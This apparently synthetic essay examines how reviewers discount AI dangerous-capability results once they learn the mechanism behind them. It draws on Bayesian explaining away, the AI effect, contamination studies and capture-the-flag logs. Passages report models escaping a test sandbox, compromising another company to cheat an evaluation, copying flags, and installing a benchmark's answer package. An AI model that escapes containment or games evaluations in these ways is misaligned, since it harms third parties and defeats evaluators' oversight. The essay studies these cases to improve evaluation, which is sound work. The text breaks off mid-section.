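# Discounting AI capabilities once the mechanism is known: a bias in dangerous capability assessment

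## What it means to explain a capability away

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm. Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a practice computer network, and it succeeds. A reviewer reads the log and responds that the model only searched the web and ran standard tools. Even if this is accurate, the model still broke into the network, and the people deciding whether to release it must still work out whether the reviewer's explanation gives them any reason to worry less.

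The reviewer has applied a discount, which means lowering an estimate of capability or danger because the mechanism is known. The mechanism is the process that produced the result, such as recall, search, tool use, general reasoning or retrieval (finding and using existing information from the web, a document store or the training data). In probability theory, "explaining away" means becoming less confident in one cause of an observed effect after learning of another sufficient cause. By extension, people explain a capability away when they dismiss it because they know its mechanism. Some of these discounts are sound, and the probability calculation behind the term helps to identify them.

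A capability is what people can make a system do under stated conditions, whatever process produces the result. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring skills from one language model to another, contains a formal definition in the same spirit. A capability is a measurable behaviour, and a model M has it if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[\, m(M; q, p) \,\right] \geq \tau$$

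The evaluator samples queries q and prompts p from a range of similar ones, scores each answer with the metric m, and checks that the average stays clearly above a set threshold τ. The result must hold under small changes of wording, and no term in the formula refers to the mechanism.

The average may be the wrong statistic for a test of danger, because a determined attacker will keep trying prompts until one works well. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. They try better prompts, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), more computation, or a better scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and divides the task into steps. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or similar steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a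 model can acquire only through explicit training. An evaluator who stops too early will mistake a latent capability for an absent one.

Developers run many of these tests on their own models. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also run them. Red teams do some of the testing by trying to make a system cause or assist harm, to find out what is possible. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. The baseline is what they can achieve without the model, and the uplift is how much more they can achieve with it.

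A developer may use evaluation results to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. It may have set a capability threshold, a stated level of capability that calls for those safeguards, and may have made an if-then commitment, a promise to take a specific protective step if a model reaches the threshold. If a reviewer wrongly judges that a result falls below the threshold, nobody takes that step. If an evaluator overstates a result, the developer holds back a useful model unnecessarily, and fewer people will believe the next warning.

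### Three claims in one remark

Someone who says that a system "only searched the web and ran standard tools" can mean that it is not intelligent, that it is not dangerous, or that its skill is not general, so that it would fail on a network whose weaknesses nobody has written about. This ambiguity makes it easy to argue for one claim and conclude another, but each needs different evidence. Judging intelligence requires some account of what intelligence is. Judging generality requires tests on unfamiliar cases, and judging danger requires knowing who would use the system, for what, and what obstacles they would face.

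CSIS counts a capability as dangerous if it substantially lowers some obstacle on a plausible route to harm, whether or not intelligence is involved. A printed list of working passwords, for example, would help a thief even though it has no intelligence.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, considers the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. If the doctrine is true, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance while only one behaved intelligently, because their processing differed. Both would still help the same users break into the same networks, so they would be equally dangerous. A finding that a system lacks intelligence therefore cannot by itself show that it is harmless.

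Generality is more closely connected with danger. Evaluators see only a sample of what a model does, and knowing the mechanism helps them predict the rest. A model that can only repeat published attacks poses little threat to a network whose owners have fixed every published flaw, but many owners have not, and attackers can choose to target their networks. Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that the level of understanding a conversation requires depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines ever have absolute understanding. Similarly, an attack with a narrow purpose requires only a narrow skill.

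A model can reveal a dangerous capability even when its evaluation score is invalid. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. By OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A reviewer could truthfully say that the models had looked up answers, and would be right to disregard any score they earned that way. But the models had broken into a company to get those answers, which showed a more serious capability than a good score would have.

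### The AI effect

People have been inclined to discount programs once they understand how they work for about as long as conversational software has existed. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and tried to fit a template to it. For example, one template splits "It seems that you hate me" into the words before "you", the word "you", the words in between, and "me". A reassembly rule then puts "hate" into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you", and no step depends on what "hate" means.

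Weizenbaum began his ELIZA paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but once somebody explains the inner workings in plain language, the "magic crumbles away" and leaves a collection of procedures, each easy to follow. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted readers to reassess ELIZA in this way, and the discount was fair in that case because the program's rules show how little it could do beyond keeping a conversation going.

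Later observers noticed the same reaction to much more complex programs. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) starts from a remark by Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The computer scientist Larry Tesler had put the same idea in one line around 1970. In *CV*, a page of adages and coinages, he gives the original wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", though people usually quote it as a statement about "artificial intelligence". He attributes the reaction to human pride, because many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence and so conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

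By 2002 the pattern had a name, "the AI effect". Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) illustrates it with handwriting recognition. Once engineers had turned this technology into a useful product, people decided it had never been AI. The article also quotes the MIT researcher Rodney Brooks, who said that each piece of AI "stops being magical" once somebody works it out.

These remarks describe two different points at which a machine loses credit. In Tesler's line, it happens as soon as the machine succeeds, while for Weizenbaum and Brooks it happens when people find out how the machine does it. Garson's *Quote*, a message to a linguists' mailing list that puts such sayings in order of date, includes anonymous examples of both: "If it works, it isn't AI" from 1984 and "If you understand how it works, it isn't AI" from 1985. The 1985 saying is closest to what the reviewer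 of a dangerous capability evaluation does when they have a log of the run.

Krašovec examines at length the case of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game go in 2016. Before the match, people thought that go required something like artistic intuition and was therefore beyond machines. Afterwards, critics classed go with puzzles, and the scholar Kate Crawford described the play of such programs as "statistical analysis at scale". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had met a similar response in 1997. Krašovec accepts Crawford's description and asks why statistical analysis at that scale should not count as intelligence, given that one could equally call Lee Sedol's play mere neurochemical activity. This is a fair reply to Crawford, but the AlphaGo case is thin evidence of a general bias because it rests on a handful of critics, and the older material consists of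 sayings. Together they show that the reaction occurs, without establishing how common it is or whether it has ever altered a judgment about danger.

Not every such demotion is a bias. A person who learns how a program works may realise that the task never tested what everyone thought it did. If Block's doctrine is right, information about the internal process should change a verdict on intelligence. Block supported it with an imaginary machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, but by looking up each reply in an immense store of prepared conversations. Philosophers dispute what this example shows. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour and not to its inner process. *Intelligence at any price?* (2023) points out that AI has from its beginning defined itself by the premise that thinking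 without life is possible. People who reject that premise will not call any program intelligent, before or after learning how it works, so they cannot fairly be accused of changing their standard.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner use the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot model some cognitive capacity because its operations can be described in humbler terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction (guessing the next piece of a text). A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. The inference is valid only with evidence that a system fitting the humbler description cannot have the capacity. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) grants that engineers build and train language models on next-token prediction but argues that the reduction "sells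 LLMs short", since users would not be satisfied with just any next token. By the same standard, a reviewer who dismisses a capability as "only retrieval" needs some evidence that retrieval cannot supply what the harm requires.

### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, classify the mistakes that come from judging language models by human standards without good reason. They distinguish performance, which is how closely behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, from competence, which is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats may perform well without competence, and one who panics may fail despite having it. Researchers often warn that a language model may score well without being competent, but Millière and Rathkopf observe that they seldom consider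 whether a model that scores badly may still be competent.

They call that neglect auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something else may have caused it. The task may make an irrelevant demand. Hu and Frank, whose work they cite, tested models' grasp of grammar by asking which of two sentences was better English, and also by comparing the probabilities that the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often produced better results, because it did not require the model to judge grammar explicitly. A model may also fail because it has too little room to compute, and then solve the problem once it can write out intermediate steps. Processes inside the network can also interfere with each other. Small networks that had already learned a general method for modular addition (sums that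 wrap round, as on a clock face) kept making errors until a later phase of training removed the answers they had memorised earlier.

The paper describes a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues found that the models did as well as or better than the average person on letter-string puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and inferred that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Whichever side is right, an evaluator of dangerous capabilities has to remember that an attacker can give the model an interpreter.

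The other error, mechanistic chauvinism, is to treat a machine's success as lacking real competence only because the machine works differently from a human. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition that differs somewhat from the one people use. The difference is no reason to deny that the model can add. The test is whether its strategy is robust and works on new cases. A model that relied on a lookup table of memorised sums would fail this test, since it could not answer a sum missing from the table. The mechanism therefore still matters on their account, because an observer can use it to judge how well the model will perform on new cases.

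The lookup table example is about cognitive competence, and it has to be reconsidered when the subject is danger. A table of working attack methods is not competence at hacking either. It is useless against a system that none of its entries fits, but anyone who needs one of its entries can still use it. A reviewer who has shown that a model works like such a table has learned something about the model's limits, but must still find out how many real targets the entries cover and whether attackers already had them.

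### The ELIZA effect

The opposite error also goes back to Weizenbaum's program. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding, feeling or ability into a computer's fluent output. Krašovec defines it as attributing intelligence to AI that does not behave intelligently. Weizenbaum explained in 1966 how it arises. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, rather than concluding that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. People who typed to ELIZA made the same assumption, and credited the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they had supplied themselves.

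Krašovec thinks that people commonly overestimated programs when they were weak and commonly deny their abilities now that they are strong. No count of cases supports this, and both reactions are easy to find today. People who react in either way judge every system by how closely it resembles a human mind. Millière and Rathkopf, who write mainly against underestimation, warn that "fighting one bias by entrenching another won't foster impartiality". They think that looking inside the model does not guarantee protection against bias, because researchers can pick out a circuit in a large network that looks meaningful but contributes little to what the network does.

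In dangerous capability evaluation, the ELIZA effect can lead evaluators to judge a model dangerous because it sounds like an expert. A model may explain uranium enrichment fluently and correctly. As CSIS notes, the explanation doesn't provide centrifuges or fissile material, and those are the obstacles that matter for an ordinary person. A state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry might get real help from the same explanation.

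## When a known mechanism should lower the estimate of danger

Explaining away has an exact meaning in probability theory, and it justifies a smaller discount than people often take from it. Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, illustrate the reasoning with a barn that burns down. The fire makes careless smoking and faulty wiring both more probable. If an inspector then finds faulty wiring, smoking becomes less probable again, although the inspector has found no evidence against it. For an effect E with possible causes A and B, the pattern is

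$$P(A \mid E, B) \;<\; P(A \mid E) \;<\; P(A \mid E, \neg B)$$

In words, once the effect has occurred, belief in A falls on finding B and rises on ruling B out.

Now let the effect be a passed test. Write T for "the system passes", S for "it has general skill at this kind of task" and M for "it has memorised the answer". Suppose that before the test an evaluator gives S a probability of 0.30 and M a probability of 0.40, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that the system passes if and only if at least one of them is true. Then

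$$P(T) = 1 - (0.70 \times 0.60) = 0.58$$

$$P(S \mid T) = \frac{0.30}{0.58} \approx 0.52$$

$$P(S \mid T, M) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.40} = 0.30$$

Passing the test raises the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the system is skilled from 0.30 to 0.52. Learning that the system had memorised the answer returns the estimate to 0.30, because the system would then have passed whether or not it was skilled. Concluding that "it memorised the answer, so it can't do the task" lowers the estimate below 0.30, which the calculation doesn't support.

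In *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010) call a return to the starting belief "explaining away" and a fall below it "discounting", a narrower sense of the word than the one used here. Researchers generally accept that the return is rational but disagree about the further fall. The paper also lists four quantities, taken from Morris and Larrick, that determine how large the correction should be: the prior probability of each cause, how reliably a cause produces the effect, whether the causes are independent, and how many causes there are.

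Reliability matters a great deal for memorised answers. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, set out the usual formula for causes that act separately, known as the noisy-or:

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1-\lambda)\prod_i (1 - v_i)$$

The product runs over the causes that are present, v is the chance that a given cause produces the effect by itself, and λ is the chance that the effect occurs without any of them. Belief in the other causes returns to its original level only if the known cause was certain to produce the effect. If the known cause was weak, most of the increase from observing the effect remains.

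*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much exposure to test answers can raise a model's accuracy. Singh generated 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four answer choices. The right choice depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh then fine-tuned two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, so that every task had one version trained on its fact and one that was not. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, from a chance level of about 25%. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks, and a smaller gain remained when Singh changed their structure.

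With the largest of these effects, an unskilled system might pass 25% of the time, or 36% if it has seen the answer. If a skilled system always passes and the priors are the same as before, a pass raises the probability of skill to 0.59, and learning that the system had seen the answer lowers it only to 0.54. Heavier training on the answers could have a much stronger effect than Singh's light fine-tuning of two open-weight models. Still, finding a test item in the training data does not by itself show that it produced the pass.

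### When the mechanism itself takes skill

The first calculation treated skill and memory as unrelated. Retrieval is often different, since a system may need some skill to know what to search for, recognise a useful page and adapt what it finds. Keep the prior for retrieval, R, at 0.40, but suppose that retrieval is present in 70% of skilled systems and about 27% of unskilled ones. A pass still requires skill or retrieval. Then

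$$P(S \mid T) = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.27} \approx 0.61$$

$$P(S \mid T, R) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{0.40} \approx 0.53$$

The evaluator's belief in skill falls from 0.61 to 0.53, but it stays well above the initial 0.30 because successful retrieval is some evidence of skill.

Retrieval can also be a sign of weakness, if a system searches for the answer mainly when it cannot solve the problem. Suppose 20% of skilled systems retrieve, against 49% of unskilled ones. The estimated probability that the system is skilled then falls from 0.47 to 0.15, and this time a drop below the prior is correct. The reviewer therefore needs to know why the system looked the answer up.

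Logs sometimes contain the reason a model looked up an answer. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, studied capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver proves success by submitting a hidden string called a flag. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target because the target's network address failed to resolve. It then found the organisers' published solution, which contained the flag. The run did not count as a successful attack, but the lookup followed a fault in the test environment, so it is poor evidence that the model lacked the skill.

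Learning of one cause can even make another more probable, as Wellman and Henrion noted in *Explaining 'explaining away'* (1993). Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, analyse the condition that separates the two cases. For independent causes, explaining away occurs when

$$P(T \mid S,R)\,P(T \mid \neg S,\neg R) \;<\; P(T \mid S,\neg R)\,P(T \mid \neg S,R)$$

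The inequality reverses when the causes work mainly in combination. For example, a published exploit might need expert adaptation. Suppose a system with both skill and the exploit passes 90% of the time, a system with only one of them 10%, and a system with neither 5%. If the priors are independent, at 0.30 for skill and 0.40 for the exploit, a pass raises the probability of skill to 0.72, and learning that the system retrieved the exploit raises it further, to 0.79. Druzdzel and Henrion also show that an unobserved third cause can reverse the direction even when every pair of causes satisfies the condition for explaining away, so an evaluator who has overlooked a flaw in the test might move the estimate the wrong way.

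### From skill to danger

These calculations all estimate skill, which is a different variable from danger. Let D mean that the system can carry out a particular harmful task for an attacker. If the task needs only what the system memorised or retrieved, every system that passed can do it, and learning the mechanism doesn't change the estimate of danger. If the task needs something new, only a skilled system can do it, so D is true exactly when S is. In that case, the estimate of danger in the first worked example drops from 0.52 to 0.30, just as the estimate of skill does.

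Most cases lie somewhere between. Let s be the current belief in skill, and let q be the probability that the memorised or retrieved material is enough for the harmful task. If a skilled system can always do the task, then

$$P(D) = s + (1-s)\,q$$

When q is 0.5, learning that the system had memorised the answer lowers the estimate of danger from 0.76 to 0.65. The correction to danger equals the correction to skill multiplied by 1 − q, so a reviewer who knows the mechanism but has no estimate of q cannot say how much to lower the danger estimate.

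The value of q depends on the attacker as well as the material. A flag from an old hacking competition gives no access to anything else, so its q is zero. A working exploit for a published flaw has a q close to the share of acceptable targets that still have the flaw. That share may be large for a criminal who will extort money from any company, but for a spy who wants the files of one ministry, it is either one or zero, depending on whether that ministry has fixed the flaw.

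Even an accurate value for D doesn't show whether the attacker could have succeeded without the model or could afford to use it. A reviewer needs to answer four questions before applying a discount.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Answer that supports a discount |
|---|---|---|
| Will the attacker have the mechanism? | Logs of where the help came from, and a check that it exists outside the test | The help existed only in the test environment |
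| Does it extend to the harmful task? | Results on fresh or altered tasks that resemble real targets | Performance collapses when the stored material no longer fits |
| Could people already do this without the model? | A comparison group with the same time and tools but no model | The group does about as well |
| What do assembly and use cost? | Expert hours, computing charges and the number of failed attempts | The attacker in question could not pay |

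A single limit in the mechanism can be enough to lower the estimate of danger, but only for the attackers and tasks it affects. For example, a high price may rule out a lone amateur but not an intelligence agency.

### Contamination and retrieval

The most familiar reason to lower the estimate is contamination, the presence of test material in the training data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method, and argues that evaluators can rarely rule contamination out, so test scores are weaker evidence of capability. The evidence is indeed weaker, but this makes the evaluator less certain that the model has the skill and does not show that the skill is absent.

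OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case of memorisation raising benchmark scores. OpenAI probed models from three companies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from public code. Each model could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the task's wording, for some tasks, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It also audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including many tests that rejected correct solutions. Because these faulty tests had lowered scores, a reviewer who corrected only for memorisation could have ended up further from the truth. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

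Memorised material comes with the model, so an attacker gets it without extra effort. How much memorisation should lower the estimate of danger therefore depends on whether the material extends to the harmful task and whether people could already find and use it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes exposure to the test items themselves from long practice on similar ones. A model that has seen three maths problems of some type may have to reason its way through a fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 can complete a familiar pattern. Both kinds of exposure spoil a test of reasoning, but a test of danger should still count an ability learned through practice if real targets resemble the practice tasks.

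Evaluators can also test whether a model has memorised answers. *Reveree* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to give a challenge's flag from the description alone, with no files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of challenges from one public collection, picoCTF, while no model gave an exact flag for any challenge from another, NYU-CTF. *AICrypto* (2025) compares 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that had none. Models tended to do worse on the challenges with published solutions. The two groups may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison does not rule out memorisation, but it is evidence against memorisation being the main explanation of the scores.

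The logs that Milner and colleagues analysed give a better idea of how large a fair correction is. Six models obtained 1,056 flags on 240 challenges. The logs showed an executed attack for 72.9% of these flags. For another 10.9%, the model had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers then checked. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Most of these unsupported flags (151) had been left exposed in the test environment, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. Exposed flags fail the question about access, since no real target offers them. Counting only executed attacks lowered each model's score by 17% to 23%, which is a sound discount that leaves most of the result intact.

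The same logs are also evidence against quick verdicts. Reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, which might suggest that it had memorized them, and found that the model had computed 115 and recalled nine. Milner and colleagues also tried to separate sound flags from unsupported ones by the type of command that produced them. Their detector triggered on 28.2% of the flags from real attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless. The same standard command may reveal an exposed answer in one run and be part of a real analysis in another.

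Evaluators also need to check what a model retrieved from the web. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, gave web search to an agent running on models that are now old, and its success rate on past competition challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 63 cases of copied flags and eight of published solutions. In one run the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which held every flag. Copied flags deserve no credit because each one solves only the challenge it came from. Using a published solution deserves some credit, since the solution explains a method that may work on any system with the same weakness. Lee and colleagues also note that human competitors normally begin by searching for relevant techniques. An evaluator who switches search off to prevent copying will therefore underestimate what an attacker with web access can do.

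One way to avoid this problem is to test agents in live competitions, whose solutions nobody has published yet. In *CTFusion*, agents solved 6.3% of live challenges, compared with 14.4% of old ones. This gap is evidence that some of their success on the old challenges did not extend to new tasks, although the live challenges may also have been harder.

### Tools, scaffolds, brute force and human help

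If a model finds a security hole using a vulnerability scanner, the scanner's role alone rarely justifies lowering the estimate of danger, because attackers can install the same tool. But the model's result should be compared with what an attacker could do with the scanner and no model. If the scanner alone finds the hole, the model has added little. It is also fair to lower the estimate if the evaluators supplied something attackers would lack, such as the target's private source code.

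The main issue with a scaffold is usually how much work and money it takes to use, and that can change quickly. Specialists may spend weeks building one, but once they publish it, the next user only has to download it. Milner and colleagues ran their models in D-CIPHER, an open-source scaffold in which a planner assigns work to other agents. They also capped model charges at $3 per attempt and counted any attempt that exceeded the cap as a failure. At that price, a model's need for a scaffold is a weak reason for reassurance. It is a stronger reason if the scaffold contains hints about the particular test tasks, because those hints will be useless against another target.

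Brute-force search means trying many possibilities until one works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A method that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker can use it if they can easily tell when an attempt has worked and can keep going after failures. Somebody probing a copy of a program on their own computer can do both. Repeated failures against a live network may alert its owners, and in a biology laboratory each failure can take weeks. Before lowering the estimate of danger, the evaluator needs evidence of an obstacle like these, and the remark that a system "just tried everything" doesn't provide it.

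When a human expert has steered the model past the points where it got stuck, the result shows what the two can do together. An evaluator who wants to know what a novice could do with the model should discount that result heavily. But a state or criminal group may employ such experts, and the evaluator then has to compare the pair with the expert working alone. It is useful to log what the expert contributed each time, since picking one of three plans the model proposed is much less help than supplying the exploit.

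### The objection from generalisation

A defender of the sceptical reviewer can reply that knowing the mechanism behind a result is the best available way to judge how far the result generalises, so ignoring it would be foolish.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides good experimental support for this view. The team tested a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks whose mechanisms researchers understood fully or partly. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two limits. The team located the internal variables the model used on familiar cases, then made changes that should not have mattered, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and tried to predict which answers would still be right. Their best method copied a variable's value from the new case into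 cases the model had already solved and checked whether the output changed as the mechanism implied. After the currency change, this method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 86% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. It was the best predictor for eight of the ten such changes tested across the five tasks.

The researchers in this experiment understood the mechanism in detail. On exam questions from mixed subjects, they understood it only partially, and the advantage over confidence scores was much less clear. A reviewer who reads a log and writes "retrieval" has a far cruder understanding than the researchers had in either case.

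A crude account of a mechanism can mislead, as a case from medicine shows. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. Doctors reasoned that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths, but two of these drugs activated a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected. In a trial of 1,827 heart attack survivors, 4.5% of those taking either drug died of abnormal heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo.

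The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a further logical difficulty, which he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism will work the same way in a new setting, we seem to need to know enough about that setting to make the original study unnecessary. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains Steel's proposed solution, which is to compare only the stages where the two settings are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers found that mice neutralise them at a stage of metabolism where rats and humans do not, and concluded that rats were the better guide to humans. Howick and colleagues object that this comparison already relied on human data and so does not escape the circle.

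Evaluators of cyberattack capabilities can often avoid this circularity by running the model on new systems that resemble real targets. The results should count for more than a prediction from the mechanism. Nobody can ethically carry out a biological attack as a test, so evaluators of biological risk have to rely more on the mechanism, and even an incomplete comparison of the stages most likely to differ is worth making.

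Howick and colleagues accept some predictions based on mechanisms. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. Doctors should have expected trouble, because they could have identified a specific stage that worked differently in the new patients: the liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have reduced liver function. Discounting a model's result is sound for the same kind of reason if the model can only follow published solutions and nobody has published anything about the target's weakness.

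Showing that the model can *only* follow published solutions is harder, because a log records the route it took but not the others it could have taken. Evaluators can block the suspected mechanism and run the test again. Lee and colleagues tried a mild version of this by telling two models not to use prior knowledge of the particular challenge. The models solved 35 of 360 challenges, compared with 49 without the instruction. An instruction is a weak way to block a mechanism, and this one may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge, but most of their success remained.

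Knowing the mechanism should lower the estimate of danger only if the mechanism doesn't extend to the harmful task. An evaluator who fully understands the mechanism still has to find out who would use the model and what those people could already do without it.

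## Experiments on how knowing the mechanism changes judgment

Suppose an evaluator learns that a model had memorised the answer to a test, and lowers the probability that it is skilled from 0.52 to 0.10 when the calculation supports a drop only to 0.30. The evaluator has discounted too much. Psychologists have looked for this error in ordinary people and have mostly found that they discount too little.

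### Reasoning about two causes

In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) paid 51 undergraduates to learn how three bodily measurements affected one another. In one scenario, either of two causes could produce the effect. For example, high absorption of water or of fructose might raise the absorption of protein. The students saw results for 32 people, one at a time, and then estimated how many of 20 new people would have a high level of one cause. The students earned 8 cents for each correct answer.

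When the effect was present, the correct probability for the first cause was 0.71, and it should have fallen to 0.60 once the students knew that the second cause was also present. Their average estimate instead rose from 0.59 without that information to 0.70 with it.

In a second experiment, with 50 undergraduates, the measurements ran from 0 to 100. Each extra point on one cause should have lowered the students' estimate of the other by 0.80 points. The students explained away, but too little. The 95% confidence interval for their reduction was 0.14 to 0.42 points, and even the upper end is only about half the correct amount.

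Other experiments have given similar results. *Failures of explaining away and screening off in described versus experienced causal learning scenarios* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2016) compared people who read a description of the causes with people who saw data. In *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures* (Derringer and Rottman, 2018), 230 online participants learned about the features of fictional microbes. The paper also collected earlier results. The table shows how much more probable the first cause is when the second is absent than when it is present.

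| Experiment | Correct difference | Average difference in people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rottman and Hastie, first experiment | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Another experiment by the same pair, with different probabilities | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Rehder and Waldmann, two conditions | 0.46 | about 0.15 and 0.25 |
| Derringer and Rottman, one of their data sets | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Rehder and Waldmann think people reason partly by association. If an effect and one of its causes are present, people expect the other cause to be present too. This error was larger among participants who read a description of the causes than among those who learned about them from data. Someone who knows an evaluation only from a written summary is closer to the first group.

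Some of this apparent error may be sound reasoning from different assumptions. Cruz and colleagues asked people about a fictional disease carried by several kinds of mosquito, without telling them exactly how the bites combined to cause it. Based on the answers, they suggested that people explain away less when they assume causes strengthen one another. An evaluator who believes successful retrieval takes skill has a similar reason to make only a small correction.

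Evaluators who reasoned like these participants would leave the estimate near 0.52, or even raise it, after learning that the model had memorised the answer, and so would overrate the model. Their answers are good evidence against a general human habit of discounting too much, but the participants were students and online workers reasoning about invented variables. Rottman and Hastie expect more explaining away when a cause is very strong or when people can picture a concrete mechanism. Both conditions apply to a reviewer with a log, who can picture the mechanism in detail, since copying the answer is about as strong a cause of a pass as there could be. Rottman and Hastie also suggest that experts may have their own rules of thumb, such as a doctor's assumption that a patient will not have two rare diseases at once.

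*Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (Fischhoff and Shaklee, 1977) gives a more specific reason for caution. It found that learning of a second possible cause did not change people's belief that the first had influenced an event. That belief weakened when they learned that the second cause had definitely influenced the event. Fischhoff and Shaklee called this pattern "the principle of minimal causation", meaning that people look for one sufficient cause and then give the others little weight.

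In the later experiments, participants knew that the second cause was present but not whether it contributed to the result. A reviewer who sees in a log that the model downloaded and ran an exploit knows that retrieval contributed, so they may discount more than those participants did. Part of that larger discount would be justified.

### Judgments of machines

None of those experiments involved a machine, and the AI effect is supposed to be a reaction to machines in particular. Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021), in *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, came close to testing Weizenbaum's claim that explanation makes the magic crumble. In five daily sessions of two and a half hours, they taught 47 students, aged 11 to 18, to build their own programs for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The students also learned how rule-based systems differ from those that learn from data.

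The researchers expected the students to think Alexa less intelligent once they understood how it worked. Instead, the average rating rose from 5.6 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of how alive or human-like Alexa was did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so the intelligence rating may have risen simply because the students enjoyed the week or felt proud of what they had made. The researchers suggest that the students found Alexa more complex than they had imagined. ELIZA's readers had the opposite experience, because its rules were much simpler than its conversation made them seem. If this explanation is right, the effect of learning a mechanism depends on what people had assumed beforehand.

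*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch food for trapped explorers. The robots behaved identically but commented on their actions differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another used ordinary language without reasons, and the third displayed only numbers. These were the robot's estimates of how useful each possible action would be, but nobody told the participants this.

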